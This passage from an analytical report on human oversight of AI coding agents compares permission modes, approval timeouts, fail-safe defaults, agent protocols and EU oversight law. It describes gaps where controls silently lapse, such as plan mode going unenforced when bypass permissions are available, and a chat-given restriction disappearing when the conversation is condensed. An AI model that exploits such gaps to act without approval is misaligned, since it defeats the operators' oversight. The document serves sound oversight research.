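Claude Code's terminal shows the active mode in words, such as "manual mode on", next to a symbol. The words are much more informative than the symbols. Manual and plan mode share a pause sign, even though the agent can be working in either mode. The other four modes share a double arrow, including "don't ask" and "bypass permissions", which handle unapproved actions in opposite ways.

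A mode's name may not fully describe what the agent can do. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent is supposed to research and propose changes without editing anything. But if the user started the terminal session with bypass permissions available, Claude Code doesn't enforce this. The agent is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes ahead without a permission prompt, even though the status bar reads "plan mode on". In the chat panel of the code editor VS Code, Claude Code still enforces the restriction.

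Shift+Tab also has two effects. It normally takes the user out of plan mode, but when a finished plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan and the agent starts work. Someone who presses it to leave plan mode could approve the plan by mistake, a mode error much like that of the pilot who turned the right knob in the wrong descent mode.

Ines's agents restarted in different modes after a weekend, and the starting mode of a real product can also vary. Auto mode began as a research preview that programmers had to switch on with a command. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Scripted runs without a person present start in Manual, as do sessions under a configuration for US health-privacy rules and sessions where the user selects auto mode but it isn't available. Most of these exceptions are cautious,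 but an operator with several sessions open can't assume they all started in the same mode.

Some restrictions never appear in the status bar. In auto mode, a user can tell the agent to wait for a review before it deploys anything, and the second model will then block deployments until the user lifts the restriction. This restriction exists only in the conversation. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, the user's message can be lost, which removes the restriction, but the status bar reads "auto mode on" both before and after. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

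Permission given in conversation is deliberately harder to use. To allow a "force-push" (overwriting a project's shared history), the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch. Typing a request to change the permission mode has no effect, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. These rules are sensible, but an operator who moves between products has to learn which typed instructions take effect in each.

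### When a request gets no answer

A request can go unanswered because a person is away or because a reviewing model fails. The table includes CoCo, an agent from the data company Snowflake, whose auto mode also uses a second model.

| Product | What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The second model's verdict | The action does not run |
| Codex | The reviewing model's verdict | The action does not run |
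| CoCo | The second model's verdict | CoCo asks the person |
| Claude Code, in auto or bypass mode | A person's answer about deleting a critical folder | Claude Code refuses after two minutes |
| Open WebUI | A person's answer | The action does not run |

None of these products lets an unreviewed action through, unlike Ines's mail agent. Snowflake's *Permission modes* calls its approach failing safe, and the refusals by Codex and Claude Code also fit that description. But the products leave the operator with different work. If the reviewing models failed overnight, she would find CoCo waiting at a prompt in the morning, while Codex and Claude Code would have refused actions and might have left tasks unfinished or tried another route.

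Claude Code's two-minute limit applies to prompts for commands that would delete something like the user's home folder. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three such prompts expire in a session, Claude Code immediately refuses further commands of this kind until the user sends a new message. Prompts triggered by the user's own rules have no time limit. A user who goes to lunch could therefore return to one expired request and another still waiting.

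Claude Code notifies the user when a second model blocks an action. If Claude Code can't read that model's verdict, it blocks the action without the usual notification, so a lack of notifications doesn't mean that every action went ahead.

These defaults can also change after an operator has learned them. In Anthropic's original account of auto mode, a run with no human available to ask shut down after repeated blocks. The current version blocks the action and lets the run continue, so an operator who relied on the shutdown as a sign of trouble would no longer see it.

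### What shared protocols settle

In April 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages between programs) that lets agents from different developers pass tasks to one another. Every task has a state from a fixed list, which includes "working", "completed" and "failed". "Input required" means that the agent has paused because it needs information or a decision. "Auth-required" (authorisation required) means that it needs credentials or access it doesn't have.

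Suppose Ines's three agents reported their states this way on the Monday when all three amber lights were on.

| | What its amber light means | Its state in Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Needs a person | Input required |
| Mail agent | Busy, nothing to do | Working |
| Stock agent | Working from old prices | Working |

She could now tell at once which agent needed her. But the state alone would no longer show that the stock agent's prices were out of date, so its developer would have to add a message. The states don't include a deadline either, so she still wouldn't know that the mail agent sends its reply after ten minutes. They also wouldn't reveal a mistake such as an order ten times too large, which would be marked "completed" like any other order.

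The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. In June 2025 it gained a standard way for a tool to ask the user for information while a task is running. The tool sends a message and a list of the fields it needs, and the agent's program displays them. The user can accept, decline or cancel (close the request without deciding), so a developer can treat a closed window differently from a refusal. The protocol does not specify how the question is worded, how it appears on the screen or how long the tool waits.

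Tools can also carry labels, such as those showing that a tool only reads data or that it can destroy it. OpenAI says Codex always asks before it uses a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only, but this depends on the tool's developer applying the label. Claude Code recognises another label for tools that always need a person's answer, but Anthropic defined it and put its own name in it, so other developers' agents may ignore it.

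OpenTelemetry, an open standard for records of software activity, includes common names for agents' actions, such as calling a tool, so one dashboard could show what several products are doing. But developers can use the standard to send records and still choose their own event names. OpenAI's Codex, for example, recorded whether someone approved an action in an event called "codex.tool_decision", and OpenAI turned the export of these records off by default. An employer who wanted to compare refusal rates across products would first have to match up their event names.

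Neither Agent2Agent nor the Model Context Protocol has urgency levels for requests to a person, such as the alarm, warning and caution levels used on ships' bridges. If ten tasks need input, each developer can decide how prominent to make its own requests.

### What laws and standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Operators must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The article doesn't require these buttons to work the same way across products. A button that stops an agent immediately and one that lets it finish its current task could both comply, if each leaves the agent in a safe state. Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that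 such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people realistically can.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Ines's agents would probably not count as high-risk because they only pay bills, answer customers and order stock, but an agent that ranked job applicants would.

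The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. It will be voluntary, but if the European Commission formally recognises it, developers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. That would give them a strong incentive to adopt any design it specifies. If it sets only general aims, developers could all comply and still build quite different displays. The makers of ships' equipment asked for testable requirements for a similar reason.

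US work on agent standards is voluntary. In early 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked companies about the security of AI agents and launched an initiative on agent standards. Microsoft replied that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, and Anthropic and Perplexity warned of approval fatigue. These companies may agree more easily on asking people for approval less often than on which actions count as high-impact. Turan's three simulated reviewers also disagreed about which actions do.

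Singapore's framework for AI agents is more specific about what should trigger an approval request, listing high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Irreversibility is probably the easiest of these to define consistently across products, because it depends less on what is normal in a particular workplace. Developers would still have to agree on borderline cases, such as an email that can be recalled for 30 seconds.

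### One screen for several agents

Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share the task or nobody is in charge. Ines's firm is in the first group because it runs all three of its agents, but it can't change what their amber lights mean.

One way to give agents common conventions is to put a single program in front of all of them. Open WebUI does this by translating its own modes into those of the agent behind it, but when that agent is Claude Code, only "full" keeps nearly the same meaning. "Auto" becomes "accept edits", so an operator who had learned that auto asks before any change would find Claude Code editing files without asking, and moving and deleting them inside the project folder. "Ask" becomes Manual, which lets the agent read files without asking.

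The designer of a common screen could find such mismatches with the kind of search Rushby used on the autopilot. The belief "auto always asks before changing a file" fails after two events, when the operator selects auto and Claude Code then edits a file without asking. Happier's *Permissions*, the guide to another program of this type, presents the modes as requests to the agent and warns that the exact behaviour depends on the provider. This is accurate, but it leaves the operator to find out the differences.

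An employer could instead choose the mode in each product that requires approval before any edit. According to the first table, these are Manual in Claude Code, read-only with approval requests in Codex, auto in Open WebUI with its own agent, and Approve in goose. Administrators can remove Claude Code's auto mode, and the ChatGPT desktop app disables modes that the organisation doesn't allow. Operators would then have only one rule to remember for all four products, but they would get many more approval requests.

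An experiment could test whether a common screen reduces mistakes. One group of operators would oversee three agents through the developers' own interfaces, and another group would oversee the same agents through the common screen. The researchers would interrupt both groups at intervals and ask what each agent could do next without permission.

The researchers would need about 290 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in wrong answers from 30 percent with the separate interfaces to 20 percent with the common screen. They would need more if each person answered several times, because one person's answers tend to be similar. The trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 48 answers for each display.

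The experiment should include at least one agent for which the common label is wrong, as "auto" is for Claude Code. With Claude Code, for example, operators who trusted the label would probably do worse than those who saw its own status bar. The common screen could therefore reduce errors on average but increase the number of serious ones, such as leaving an agent free to delete files because the operator believes it will ask first.
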